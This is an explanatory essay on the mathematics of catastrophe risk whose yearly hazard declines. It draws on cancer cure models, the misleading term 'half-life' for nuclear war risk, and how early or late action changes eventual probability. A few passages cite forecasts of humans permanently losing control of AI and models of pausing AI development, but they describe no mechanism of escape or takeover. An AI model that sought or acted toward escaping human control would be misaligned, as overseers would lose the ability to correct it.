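In a mixture model, each patient is either cured or not from the outset, although nobody can observe which, whereas on a geometrically falling path every world faces the same hazard and some escape by chance. The same curve F can describe both, so the percentiles are the same, but a halfway year of 4 doesn't imply that some worlds were safe all along.

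Cancer researchers report the two parts separately. *Complete prevalence and indicators of cancer cure* has a worked example for Italian patients diagnosed with colorectal cancer in 1995 at ages 55 to 64. The cure fraction was 51 percent, and the median survival of the fatal cases was 1.8 years. By that time, about half of the 49 percent who would die of the cancer had died, so net survival (survival if the cancer were the only cause of death) had fallen to 75.7 percent. An unconditional median would not exist for these patients, since more than half of them never die of the disease. In *Characterisation of long-term cancer survivors and application of statistical cure models*, Pértega-Díaz, Balboa-Barreiro and colleagues (2020) planned a study of 1,945 colorectal cancer patients in Spain that would report the cure rate, the median survival of uncured patients, and the time by which 90 percent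 of uncured patients have died. The last two figures correspond to the halfway year and the ninety-percent year.

Eventual probability and timing are worth keeping separate partly because they can respond to different causes. In *Squamous carcinoma of the head and neck*, Gamel and Jones (1993) found that the cured fraction depended mainly on the type of tumour and whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, while the median survival of the uncured depended mainly on the patient's age and the lymph nodes. A late median also does not imply a poor chance of cure. In *Prognosis and cure of long‐term cancer survivors*, a study of more than half a million Italian patients, the cure fraction for breast cancer was 67 percent and the median survival of fatal cases in 2000 was 9.4 years. For pancreatic cancer, the cure fraction was below 20 percent and the median survival was at most half a year.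 The disease with the lower cure fraction had the earlier median there, but in the two nuclear-style examples the low-risk world reaches its halfway year three years before the high-risk world, although its catastrophe is about 18 times less likely.

Any error in P affects both percentiles, and in medicine the estimate of P comes from the end of the survival curve, where few patients remain under observation. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain the standard requirement that follow-up should last longer than the time by which every susceptible patient would have had the event. Otherwise, one can't tell from the data whether a patient who is still well at the end is cured or has not relapsed yet. In the leukaemia trial they use as an example, the survival curve levels off with more than seven years of follow-up, but it is still falling if the same data are cut off at one year.

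Putter and Andersen (2026) show in *No cure for cure models* that even a visible plateau can mislead. They simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rose and fell in waves, nearly reaching zero in each trough. Every patient would eventually have the event, so the true cured share was zero. When follow-up ended during a trough, between times 2 and 3, the standard tests found a real plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated the cured share at about 55 percent. When follow-up ended during the next trough, between times 6 and 7, the tests passed again and the estimate was about 25 percent. An analyst would therefore have placed the halfway point at the time when about 22 percent of patients had had the event using the shorter data, or about 37 percent using the longer data, instead of the correct 50 percent.

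A forecaster of nuclear war has a harder problem than these analysts because there is only one world to observe and the follow-up period has not ended. In Garwin's case, P is calculated from an assumed decline in risk rather than an observed plateau, so the precision of a figure such as "year 4" comes entirely from the formula.

Putter and Andersen also object that cure models tend to ignore competing risks, which are events that prevent the one under study. A leukaemia patient who dies in remission will never relapse, but it would be odd to call that patient cured. It would be just as odd to call a world safe from nuclear war because something else destroyed it first. Competing risks can lower the eventual probability and bring the halfway year forward, because they remove worlds that would otherwise have been exposed in later years. Suppose Garwin's path also includes a constant 1 percent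 chance each year that an unrelated disaster ends civilization. The eventual probability of nuclear war falls from 4.89 to 4.71 percent, and the halfway year moves from 4 to 3. This small change is enough to move the halfway year because, without the competing risk, the probability accrued by year 3 was only just short of half the eventual total.

### Why a high total risk brings the halfway point forward

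In the low-risk example, the halfway point comes at 3.05 years, almost the same as the 3.1 years the hazard takes to halve. In the high-risk example, it comes at 6.2 years, less than half of the 13.5 years the hazard takes to halve.

The difference comes from how many worlds are still exposed. Each year contributes its hazard multiplied by the probability of surviving to the start of that year. In the low-risk example, the hazard in year 4 is about half its starting value, and 97.6 percent of worlds are still exposed, so year 4 contributes about half as much as year 1. In the high-risk example, the hazard has fallen to about half its starting value by year 14, but only 36 percent of worlds are still exposed. Year 14 therefore contributes 1.9 percentage points, less than a fifth of the 10 points that year 1 contributed.

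The promotion time model, a second type of cure model, gives another way to see this. As Putter and Andersen describe it, its survival function is S(t) = exp(−θQ(t)), where Q is an ordinary distribution function that reaches one. The falling hazard fits this form exactly, with θ = H and Q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt). The model grew out of work on tumours, where a patient might be left with a random number of dangerous cells, θ on average. Each cell would cause a relapse after a random delay, and the patient relapses when the shortest delay ends. If the cells are replaced with potential wars, the median delay for a single potential war is ln 2/k, the hazard halving time.

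In the low-risk example, worlds that have a war average 1.03 potential wars, so the first is nearly always the only one and its date follows the single-war pattern. In the high-risk example, the average is 2.36. Only the first war counts, and the first of several tends to come sooner than a typical one.

The effect depends on the total risk alone and not on the shape of the decline. Suppose a share x of the cumulative hazard H has accumulated so far. Then the share of the eventual probability that has accrued is

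F/P = (1 − e^(−Hx)) / (1 − e^(−H)),

and this equals one half when x = −ln(1 − P/2)/H. That value of x is close to one half when P is small, and it shrinks as P grows. The middle column below holds for any hazard with a finite total, while the last column assumes a geometric decline in continuous time.

| Eventual probability | Share of the cumulative hazard accumulated by the halfway point | Halfway point as a share of the hazard halving time |
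|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| 25% | 46.4% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 41.5% | 77.4% |
| 75% | 33.9% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| 99% | 14.8% | 23.2% |

For an eventual probability of up to about 10 percent, the hazard halving time estimates the halfway point with an error of less than 4 percent. The estimate is poor when the eventual probability is above 50 percent.

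Some current forecasts have totals that high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. Its reference scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of capability development, so the path is very different from Garwin's, but the middle column still applies. The first half carries a quarter of the hazard but, by the formula above, accounts for 39 percent of the eventual probability.

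As H becomes very large, the halfway point of a geometric decline approaches ln 2/h, the median survival time under a constant hazard. The high-risk example is close to this limit, with a halfway point of 6.2 years compared with a median of 6.6 years under a constant risk of 10 percent a year. In the low-risk example, the reduction factor almost entirely determines the halfway point, so doubling the starting risk would hardly change it. In the high-risk example, the starting risk mostly determines the halfway point, because half of the eventual probability accrues before the decline has much effect.

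## Is the halfway year a half-life?

The halfway year, like a half-life, marks the point by which half of something has happened. In physics, a half-life also implies much more, and most of that is wrong for a catastrophe whose yearly risk is falling.

Half of the atoms in a sample of uranium-239 decay in about 23 minutes. Half of the remainder decay in the next 23 minutes, and so on, which leaves an eighth of the sample after about 70 minutes. It doesn't matter when the clock starts. An atom that has already lasted an hour has the same even chance of decaying in the next 23 minutes as it had at the beginning, and if you wait long enough every atom decays. With a half-life of T, the share still intact after time t is

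2^(−t/T).

One number therefore gives the whole curve. Ninety percent of any radioactive sample has decayed after 3.32 half-lives, whatever the element.

A world with a constant yearly risk behaves like one of these atoms. Its eventual probability of catastrophe is one, so the halfway year is simply the year by which half of all such worlds have had the catastrophe, and survivors face the same wait again. For that world, "half-life" is the right word. Once the yearly risk starts to fall, the word could refer to any of three quantities:

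- the hazard halving time, in which the yearly risk itself falls by half;
- the median survival time, by which half of all worlds have had the catastrophe;
- the halfway year, by which half of the eventual probability has accrued.

### Gross's thirty-five years

David Gross, a winner of the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, ended a lecture in Erlangen in March 2026 by saying, "The half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years". According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, Gross had just estimated that the risk of nuclear war had risen from 1 percent a year to about 2 percent. A press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) quotes a similar statement he made that summer, which put the half-life of civilization at 34 years.

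Both figures are median survival times under a constant risk of 2 percent a year. If the 2 percent is a continuous rate, the median is ln 2/0.02, or 34.7 years. If it is the chance of war in each whole year, the survival probability 0.98ⁿ reaches one half after 34.3 years.

Gross's use of "half-life" is correct if the risk stays at 2 percent, but Gross doesn't seem to think it must. By the same account, the risk has doubled since the end of the last century, and at Lindau Gross and two other laureates were asking governments to reduce it. The word "currently" suggests a more charitable reading, in which the 35 years describe today's level of danger and don't predict how it will change. Demographers do the same when they calculate life expectancy from this year's death rates, knowing that the rates will change before today's babies are old.

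Suppose instead that the risk starts at Gross's 2 percent and falls by a fifth each year, as in Garwin's example. The eventual probability of nuclear war is then 9.6 percent, too low for a median survival time to exist, and the halfway year is year 3. Here are the three quantities for this path and for the paths already discussed.

| Path | Eventual probability | Hazard halving time | Median survival time | Halfway year |
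|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, constant | 100% | none | 34.3 years | 35 |
| 2%, falling by 20% a year | 9.6% | 3.1 years | none | 3 |
| 1%, falling by 20% a year (low-risk example) | 4.9% | 3.1 years | none | 4 |
| 10%, falling by 5% a year (high-risk example) | 87.2% | 13.5 years | 7.9 years | 7 |

The worlds in the top two rows start with the same risk, and the second is safer in every later year. But the first has a halfway year of 35 and the second has one of 3, so someone who took these for half-lives would conclude that the second world was in far more danger. A median survival time of 3 years would require a risk of about 21 percent a year, ten times the figure used in the calculation.

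Even a slower fall than Garwin's would change the 35-year median. If the 2 percent risk fell by 1 percent of its value each year, the median survival time would lengthen to about 42 years. If it fell by 3 percent of its value each year, the eventual probability would be about 49 percent, so there would be no median.

The figure's meaning has also changed in retelling. In a Live Science interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, Gross calls the 35 years the "expected lifetime", which a note in brackets explains as the average time until a nuclear war. But at a constant annual risk of 2 percent, the average wait is 50 years, because the worlds that last a very long time pull the average above the median of about 35. Gross also says the chances of living another 50 years are "very small", but at the same risk, the chance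 of 50 years without a nuclear war is 36 percent. NDTV quotes Gross as calling the estimate crude and not rigorous, which is fair, but these slips are in the arithmetic and would remain even if the 2 percent were exactly right.

Scientific American makes another slip when it explains the half-life as a 50 percent chance that our species will be extinct. The 2 percent is a chance of nuclear war, which could kill a very large number of people without killing everyone.

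### Do equal times bring equal halvings?

A quantity with a half-life halves over every interval of that length. The relevant quantity here is the outstanding probability, the part of the eventual probability that hasn't accrued after n years. It is P − F(n), which equals S(n) − S(∞), where S(∞) is the chance that the catastrophe never happens. If the halfway point were a half-life, the outstanding probability would halve again after the same interval, and again after that.

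In the high-risk example, it doesn't. The outstanding probability starts at 87.2 percent and takes 6.2 years to halve. The next halving takes 7.7 years and the one after that 9.2. (These figures interpolate between whole years.)

| Already accrued, as a share of the eventual probability | Years elapsed | Time until the outstanding probability next halves | Chance that a world still intact at this point ever has the catastrophe |
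|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.2 years | 87.2% |
| 50% | 6 | 7.7 years | 77.3% |
| 75% | 14 | 9.2 years | 63.0% |
| 87.5% | 23 | 10.7 years | 45.9% |
| 93.75% | 34 | 11.8 years | 29.8% |

The intervals lengthen toward 13.5 years, the hazard halving time. A forecaster who treated 6.2 years as a half-life would expect about 97 percent of the eventual probability to have accrued after five half-lives, or 31 years. The true share is 93 percent, so the forecaster would put the remaining risk at less than half its true size. Someone who treated 6.2 years as a median survival time would do worse, expecting about 3 percent of worlds to be intact after 31 years when 19 percent are.

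The last column of the table shows why the intervals lengthen. A world that has survived for n years and makes a fresh forecast has a chance of (S(n) − S(∞))/S(n) of ever having the catastrophe. After m more years, the part of that chance still outstanding, seen from the date of that forecast, is (S(n + m) − S(∞))/S(n). The survivor's halfway point comes when the second expression is half of the first. S(n) cancels, leaving the condition for the original forecaster's outstanding probability to halve after year n. The time that halving takes is therefore the same as the survivor's wait to the halfway point, so the two lengthen together.

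A world that reaches the first halfway point in the high-risk example starts again with a yearly risk of about 7.3 percent instead of 10. Because the reduction factor is still 0.95, its total remaining risk is lower than the original total, which puts the next halfway point closer to the hazard halving time. The survivor therefore has to wait 7.7 years for it, compared with 6.2 years for the first. A uranium atom's half-life, by contrast, stays the same however long the atom has survived. The longer wait doesn't depend on the survivor learning that the danger was smaller than it looked, since the whole path of yearly risk was known from the start.

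The low-risk example nearly passes the test. Its first three halvings take 3.05, 3.08 and 3.09 years, approaching a limit of 3.11, and nobody could detect differences that small in a real forecast.

### Can you get the ninety-percent year from the halfway year?

With a true half-life, you can multiply by 3.32 to find when ninety percent has gone. For a geometrically falling risk, the closed formula gives the ratio of the ninety-percent time to the halfway time as

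ln[1 + ln(1 − 0.9P)/H] / ln[1 + ln(1 − 0.5P)/H].

The rate of decline k has cancelled, so the ratio depends only on the total risk.

| Eventual probability | Cumulative hazard H | Ninety-percent time divided by halfway time |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 3.38 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.70 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 4.02 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 4.25 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.28 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.09 |
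| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.82 |
| close to 100% | very large | 3.32 |

The ninety-percent time is 3.32 times the halfway time both when the total risk H is tiny and when it is enormous, because the outstanding probability shrinks exponentially in both cases. This happens for a tiny H because the hazard itself shrinks exponentially, and for an enormous H because the worlds still without a catastrophe dwindle under a nearly constant hazard. In between, the first half of the eventual probability accrues quickly under the large early hazard, and the rest accrues after the hazard has fallen noticeably. This lengthens the ninety-percent time relative to the halfway time, most of all when H is between 2.5 and 3.

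The high-risk example is close to that peak. Its halfway point on the smooth curve is 6.4 years, so the half-life rule would put the ninety-percent point at 21 years, but it is actually at 26.8 years. A forecaster who knows only that the decline is geometric and that the halfway point is 6.4 years can place the ninety-percent point between 21 and 27 years.

Knowing both percentiles doesn't determine the total risk either. Their ratio rises and then falls as the total risk increases, so a ratio of 4.02 fits eventual probabilities of both 75 percent and 99.4 percent. The published percentiles, given in whole years, are also too coarse for this kind of inference. In the low-risk example they are 4 and 11, and their ratio of 2.75 is impossible on the smooth curve and comes entirely from rounding up.

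### When is the name nearly harmless?

If the eventual probability is below about 10 percent, the halfway point nearly coincides with the hazard halving time, and each successive halving of the remaining risk takes almost the same time. Reaching the ninety-percent point takes between 3.32 and 3.38 times as long as reaching the halfway point. In that range, "the remaining risk has a half-life of about three years" is a good description of Garwin's path.

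The sentence is about the remaining risk. The atoms in a radioactive sample disappear, but 95 percent of the worlds on Garwin's path are still there at the end, when the danger has gone. A reader who hears "the half-life of civilization is three years" will naturally picture civilizations disappearing. So the word is safe for a low-risk path if the forecaster says what is halving. Even then it doesn't show the size of the risk, because eventual probabilities of 5 percent and 0.005 percent can have the same half-life.

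### How librarians, anaesthetists and AI researchers met the same problem

Librarians borrowed "half-life" from physics to describe how fast publications go out of use. In a Hungarian history of the term, *A szakirodalom-avulás „felezési idő" mutatószámának a Burton-Kebler szerzőpároshoz való kötése*, Száva-Kováts (2002) finds it in a 1944 article by Charles Gosnell, who estimated that a college library's books had a half-life of about fourteen years.

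In 1958 the physicist J. D. Bernal distinguished two half-lives for information. The "true half-life" of a piece of information was the time after publication by which half of all its uses had occurred. The "back half-life" was the period, counted back from a given date, that contained half of the references made to a group of papers. Like the halfway year, the true half-life marks half of a total that will only be complete in the future. Bernal thought it extremely difficult to evaluate and recommended the back half-life for practical use. A forecaster of catastrophe can't use the backward version, because there are no past catastrophes of the relevant kind to count.

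The usual reference for the term is Burton and Kebler (1960), *The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, although they were criticising a word already in circulation. They compared the literature with the decay curve of uranium-239 and noted that old papers fall out of use but don't disintegrate. Their working definition of half-life was the time during which half of the currently active literature was published. They granted the analogy some validity. However, in the closing lines, which Száva-Kováts quotes, they called the term possibly "unfortunate", because a literature's half-life can change as the subject changes, whereas an isotope's is part of its nature.

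A year later, in *Technical Reports in Physics Literature*, Burton and Green counted 335 citations to technical reports in two American physics journals and found that half of the cited reports were less than 2.4 years old. In a footnote, they wrote that people had been calling this figure the "literature half-life" but that it should more properly be called the median age. They described the age distribution as the product of a growth curve and a decay curve, and used "half-life" for the decay curve, giving it a value of 2.1 years. The hazard halving time and the halfway point need the same distinction, since the first is a half-life and the second is a median.

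Száva-Kováts counted 118 citations of the 1960 article up to 2000 and eight of the 1961 one, none of which mentioned the proposed change of name. Line (1970), in *The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature*, warned that half-lives varied widely between studies and that many were not valid beyond the sample they came from. Line and Sandison (1974), in *‘Obsolescence’ and changes in the use of literature with time*, described numerous papers that use "half-life" for the time in which an item receives half the uses it will ever receive, and complained that the underlying idea of obsolescence was very rarely defined.

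Anaesthetists had more success in changing the vocabulary. They used to judge how long a drug would act by its elimination half-life, a measure of how fast the body gets rid of it. But an anaesthetic also leaves the blood by spreading into other tissues. After a short infusion, those tissues hold little of the drug, so its concentration in the blood falls quickly. After a long one, they have filled up, and the fall depends more on elimination. The time the concentration takes to halve therefore depends on how long the patient has been receiving the drug.

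In *Context-Sensitive Half-Time in Multicompartment Pharmacokinetic Models for Intravenous Anesthetic Drugs*, Hughes, Glass and Jacobs (1992) simulated infusions of six drugs, lasting from one minute to eight hours and longer, and calculated how long the blood concentration took to fall by half after each infusion stopped. They called this time the "context-sensitive half-time", where the context is the length of the infusion. In *Half time or Half life*, one of the three recalls that they chose "half-time" to distinguish it from the elimination half-life. The difference matters in the operating theatre because, of three related opioids, alfentanil had the shortest elimination half-life but sufentanil had the shortest effect, especially in shorter procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration soon put the new term in the package insert for the anaesthetic propofol.

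The high-risk example also shows that a halving time is incomplete without a starting date. Its halving time is 6.2 years for a world at the start of the path and 9.2 years for one that has already survived for 14 years.

The most recent case comes from AI. The research organisation METR measures the task length, in human working time, at which an AI agent's success rate drops to 50 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If so, the 50 percent length is the agent's half-life. Ord points out that a half-life is the median remaining lifespan from any starting time, which is possible only if the hazard is constant.

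Comparing two percentiles tests that assumption, much as in the table of ratios above. Under a constant hazard, the longest task an agent can do with 50 percent success should be ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the longest it can do with 80 percent success. Ord noted that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two lengths were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and thought this close enough given the noise. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the ratio at four to six across models. A hazard that was highest early in a task and then fell would produce a ratio above 3.1.

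In February 2026 Ord accepted this reading in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relying on a re-analysis that fitted Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling one. Every AI model's value was below 1, mostly around 0.6, and Ord concluded that AI agents probably don't have a half-life after all. The half-life model had therefore overestimated success on short tasks, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time is probably shorter than its 50 percent length would suggest.

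This conclusion may have been too quick. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average over all tasks looks like a falling hazard, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within each task and enough variation between tasks, the fitted Weibull value was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

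Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If a task has a constant hazard, an agent's chance of succeeding twice in a row equals its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard falls within tasks, two successes should be rarer than that, and if it rises they should be more common. In METR's data, Zhao found no statistically clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier of METR's two data releases, the results pointed towards a rising hazard. In the later release, that finding depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which the data can't confirm. So it is still unclear whether these agents have a half-life, even though researchers can rerun the tasks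 thousands of times.

### What to say instead

Burton's footnote is a good example to follow because it replaces the metaphor with the name of the statistic. The halfway year is a conditional median, which a forecaster can explain in ordinary words.

If the risk of nuclear war stays at 2 percent a year, there is an even chance of one within about 35 years.

If a risk starts at 2 percent and falls by a fifth each year, a forecaster can write, "The chance that a nuclear war ever happens is just under 10 percent, and about half of that chance falls in the first three years." If the speed of the decline matters, the forecaster can add that the yearly risk halves roughly every three years. All of this can be said without the word "half-life", and a reader can't mistake the three years for the time civilization has left.

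## Does an early halfway year mean that early action removes most of the risk?

On Garwin's path, more than half of the eventual probability of nuclear war accrues in the first four years, and four years of complete safety would remove more than half of the risk. But when the total risk is high, making the early years safe removes a much smaller share of the risk than accrues in those years, because a world that avoids the catastrophe early can still have it later.

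### What becomes of the rescued worlds

Suppose people eliminate the hazard in years 1 to n and leave every later hazard as it was. The first n factors in the survival product then equal one, so the chance of never having the catastrophe rises from S(∞) to S(∞)/S(n). The eventual probability falls by the same amount,

S(∞)/S(n) − S(∞) = F(n) · S(∞)/S(n).

Here F(n) is the share of worlds that the action rescues. The other factor, S(∞)/S(n), is the chance that a world still intact after year n never has the catastrophe. A rescue lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe only if the rescued world also avoids it in every later year.

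In the low-risk example, nearly all the worlds spared an early war would never have one. Out of 100,000 worlds on Garwin's path, about 2,920 have a nuclear war in the first four years. If those years carried no risk, about 59 of those 2,920 worlds would have a war later. Removing the risk from the first four years therefore cuts the eventual probability by 58.5 percent, slightly less than the 59.7 percent that accrues in them.

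The result is very different in the high-risk example. Out of 1,000 worlds, 872 eventually have the catastrophe, 468 of them in the first seven years. If early action prevents the catastrophe in those 468 worlds during that period, 355 of them still have it later. The eventual probability falls only from 87.2 to 75.9 percent, a cut of about an eighth, although 54 percent of the original probability had accrued by year 7.

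Suppose instead that people could eliminate every hazard after year 7 but left the first seven years unchanged. The total would fall from 872 worlds to 468, a gain of 404 worlds compared with 113 for the early action. The later years account for less than half of the accrued probability, but they hold 69 percent of the cumulative hazard. The accrued probability makes the first seven years look worse than they are because the later hazards apply only to worlds that survived those years.

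How far the inference fails depends only on the eventual probability. At the exact halfway point, the survival probability is 1 − P/2. Removing all the hazard up to then takes the eventual probability from P to

1 − (1 − P)/(1 − P/2) = P/(2 − P),

whatever the shape of the decline.

| Eventual probability before | Eventual probability after removing all hazard up to the halfway point | Share of the eventual probability removed |
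|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0% |

Under a constant hazard, where the eventual probability is one, removing any finite number of years achieves nothing in the long run.

Vaupel and Yashin (1987), in *Repeated Resuscitation*, asked how many times a person can expect to have their life saved as death rates fall. The same question applies to worlds. In the smooth version of the high-risk example, each world faces about two potential catastrophes on average, and 61 percent of worlds face at least two, so rescuing such a world once does not make it safe. On Garwin's path, only about one world in 800 would need more than one rescue.

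### Curing cancer

Demographers have argued over the same inference. Cancer caused nearly 18 percent of deaths in the United States in 1977, so one might expect a cure to reduce mortality by 18 percent. Since everyone dies of something, one might also argue that people would only die of heart disease instead. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, called this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, and argued that the benefit depends on how long people saved from one cause live before another kills them. At 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added about 2.3 years, or 3 percent, to the life expectancy of American men.

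The formula above follows the same logic, but the world has two advantages over the patient. First, it can avoid the catastrophe altogether, whereas a person's death can only come earlier or later, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out in a warning about counts of "avoided" deaths. Second, human death rates climb with age, so someone who survives cancer at 70 soon faces a high risk from something else, but a world on a geometrically falling path faces less danger each year, so a rescue gives it time to reach the safer years.

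Keyfitz also found that the gains from eliminating two causes separately don't add up to the gain from eliminating both. In the high-risk example, the early action alone saves 113 worlds out of 1,000 and the late action alone saves 404, but doing both saves 872. The other 355 worlds need both actions, because they would have the catastrophe later if only the early one were prevented.

Both calculations assume that the rescued are no more fragile than anyone else. Keyfitz thought this optimistic, since people saved from cancer would probably be more prone to other diseases, so he treated the calculated gains as upper limits. A world that would have had a nuclear war in year 3 might likewise have had unusually reckless leaders or faulty warning systems. If the rescued worlds in the high-risk example had a 90 percent chance of a later catastrophe instead of 75.9 percent, the seven safe years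 would cut the eventual probability by 4.7 points instead of 11.3. The bias could also go the other way. Nye's example of the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that a bad scare can make the following years safer, and an action that prevented the scare would also prevent people from learning from it.

### Two policies that move the halfway point in opposite directions

An early halfway year doesn't show that early action removes most of the risk. A government also can't measure a policy's success by whether the halfway year moves later.

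In the high-risk example, one policy could halve the starting risk to 5 percent and leave the rate of decline unchanged. Another could leave the starting risk unchanged but make the hazard fall by 10 percent a year instead of 5, lowering the reduction factor from 0.95 to 0.9.

| | No policy | Halve the starting risk | Double the yearly rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10% | 5% | 10% |
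| Reduction factor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Eventual probability | 87.2% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Halfway point | 6.2 years | 9.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halfway year | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Ninety-percent year | 27 | 36 | 18 |
| Accrued by the end of year 10 | 56.7% | 33.6% | 49.1% |

The two policies prevent almost the same number of catastrophes, but one moves the halfway point three years later and the other moves it nearly two years earlier.

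Halving the starting risk halves the hazard in every year, so the hazard still falls at the same rate. The halfway point moves later only because the world is more likely to survive the early years and face the later risk. Doubling the rate of decline also makes early survival more likely, but it reduces the late hazard much more than the early hazard. The remaining risk is therefore concentrated near the start, and the halfway point comes sooner.

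The second policy lowers the hazard in every year after the first, but a government that chose it and then looked only at the halfway year might conclude that the danger had become more urgent. An earlier or later halfway year is not in itself good or bad news, because it shows how the remaining probability is spread over time, not how much remains.

### Is the reduction factor more important than the starting risk?

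In the two-policy comparison, halving the starting risk did about as much good as doubling the rate of decline, whereas Avenhaus and colleagues emphasized the reduction factor. Both results are correct, and they seem to conflict because of how one measures a change in that factor.

The cumulative hazard is roughly p/(1 − r), so halving p or doubling 1 − r halves it. The table shows the exact eventual probabilities for three starting risks, with 1 − r doubling from each column to the next.

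| Starting risk | Hazard falls 5% a year (r = 0.95) | Hazard falls 10% a year (r = 0.9) | Hazard falls 20% a year (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2% | 64.2% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 63.7% | 39.8% | 22.4% |
| 2.5% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 11.8% |

Moving one row down has nearly the same effect as moving one column to the right. (The row wins by a fraction of a point, because the terms that the shortcut leaves out grow with the square of the starting risk.)

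The reduction factor looks stronger when one compares changes in r itself. Lowering r by about 5 percent, from 0.95 to 0.9, doubles 1 − r. Lowering it by just 1 percent, from 0.95 to 0.9405, reduces the cumulative hazard by 16 percent, while a 1 percent cut in the starting risk reduces it by 1 percent. The advantage shrinks as the decline gets steeper. A 1 percent cut in r reduces the cumulative hazard by 3.8 percent at Garwin's 0.8 and by 1 percent at 0.5, the same as for the starting risk.

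These percentages also don't describe comparable tasks. Reducing r by 1 percent means getting the hazard 1 percent below its original path in year 2, about 2 percent below in year 3, and 39 percent below by year 50. A government can lower the risk from now on with a single treaty, but it can't guarantee that its successors will keep finding improvements faster than they otherwise would have.

The 1989 paper's emphasis still has some merit. Cutting the starting risk can't substitute for making the risk decline, unless the cut removes it entirely. And when the decline is slow, speeding it up a little has a large effect. But the mathematics doesn't determine whether a given amount of money or diplomatic effort would change the starting risk or the rate of decline more. Without knowing that, we can't say in general which parameter matters more.

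### Four kinds of early action

"Acting early" can mean at least four different things on a falling path:

1. People remove the hazard for a single year, and the following years are as dangerous as before. An example might be a one-year agreement to keep missiles off alert.
2. People make a lasting cut, so that the hazard in every year is lower by the same proportion.
3. People make the hazard fall faster from year to year.
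4. People postpone the whole schedule. Nothing happens for a while, and then the original sequence of hazards begins.

The next table compares them. The lasting cut halves the risk, the faster decline doubles 1 − r, and the postponement gives five years with no risk.

| Action | Low-risk example: eventual probability | Low-risk example: halfway point | High-risk example: eventual probability | High-risk example: halfway point |
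|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.89% | 3.0 years | 87.2% | 6.2 years |
| Remove year 1's hazard | 3.93% | 4.1 years | 85.7% | 7.5 years |
| Lasting cut | 2.47% | 3.1 years | 63.7% | 9.2 years |
| Faster decline | 2.48% | 1.4 years | 64.2% | 4.4 years |
| Postponement | 4.89% | 8.0 years | 87.2% | 11.2 years |

Postponement delays the halfway point more than anything else in the table, but it prevents no catastrophes, because every world still has to go through the same hazards. It is easy to confuse postponing hazards with removing them, since both give people some safe years at the start. The safe years remove hazards if the danger keeps declining during them, but if the decline also stops, the world then faces the same hazards it would have faced at the start.

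A halt in the hazard's decline is much worse if the hazard itself continues during the halt. Suppose the hazard stays at its starting level for five extra years before it begins to fall. The eventual probability then almost doubles in the low-risk example, from 4.89 to 9.55 percent, and rises from 87.2 to 92.4 percent in the high-risk example. The results of models of slowing AI development depend on whether the hazard also stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause stops the hazard from jumps in capability, while the hazard from existing systems continues and falls as safety knowledge grows.

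Some measures cut the risk for more than a year but not permanently. The research organisation Rethink Priorities therefore varies how long the cut lasts when it models the value of reducing extinction risk. How much the duration matters depends on the path. In the low-risk example, halving the hazard for only ten years brings the eventual probability down to 2.73 percent, close to the 2.47 percent from a permanent halving, because little risk remains after a decade. In the high-risk example, a ten-year halving brings the eventual probability down to 80.3 percent, far above the 63.7 percent from a permanent halving.

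Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who estimate the value of preventing extinction often overlook this. Even a small reduction in the total risk over a billion years requires enormous reductions in the risk of almost every century, but people alive today mostly control the risk in their own century and those close to it. Thorstad adds that a world saved from one danger is still exposed to all the others.

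Thorstad's main example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed this would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent, and one of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of human life saved. Thorstad recalculated this assuming a total extinction risk, from all causes, of 20 percent per century, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the 1 percent reduction also lasts for only one century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 percent per century, the cost is still $18 to $50, or $1,800 to $5,000 if the reduction lasts for only one century.

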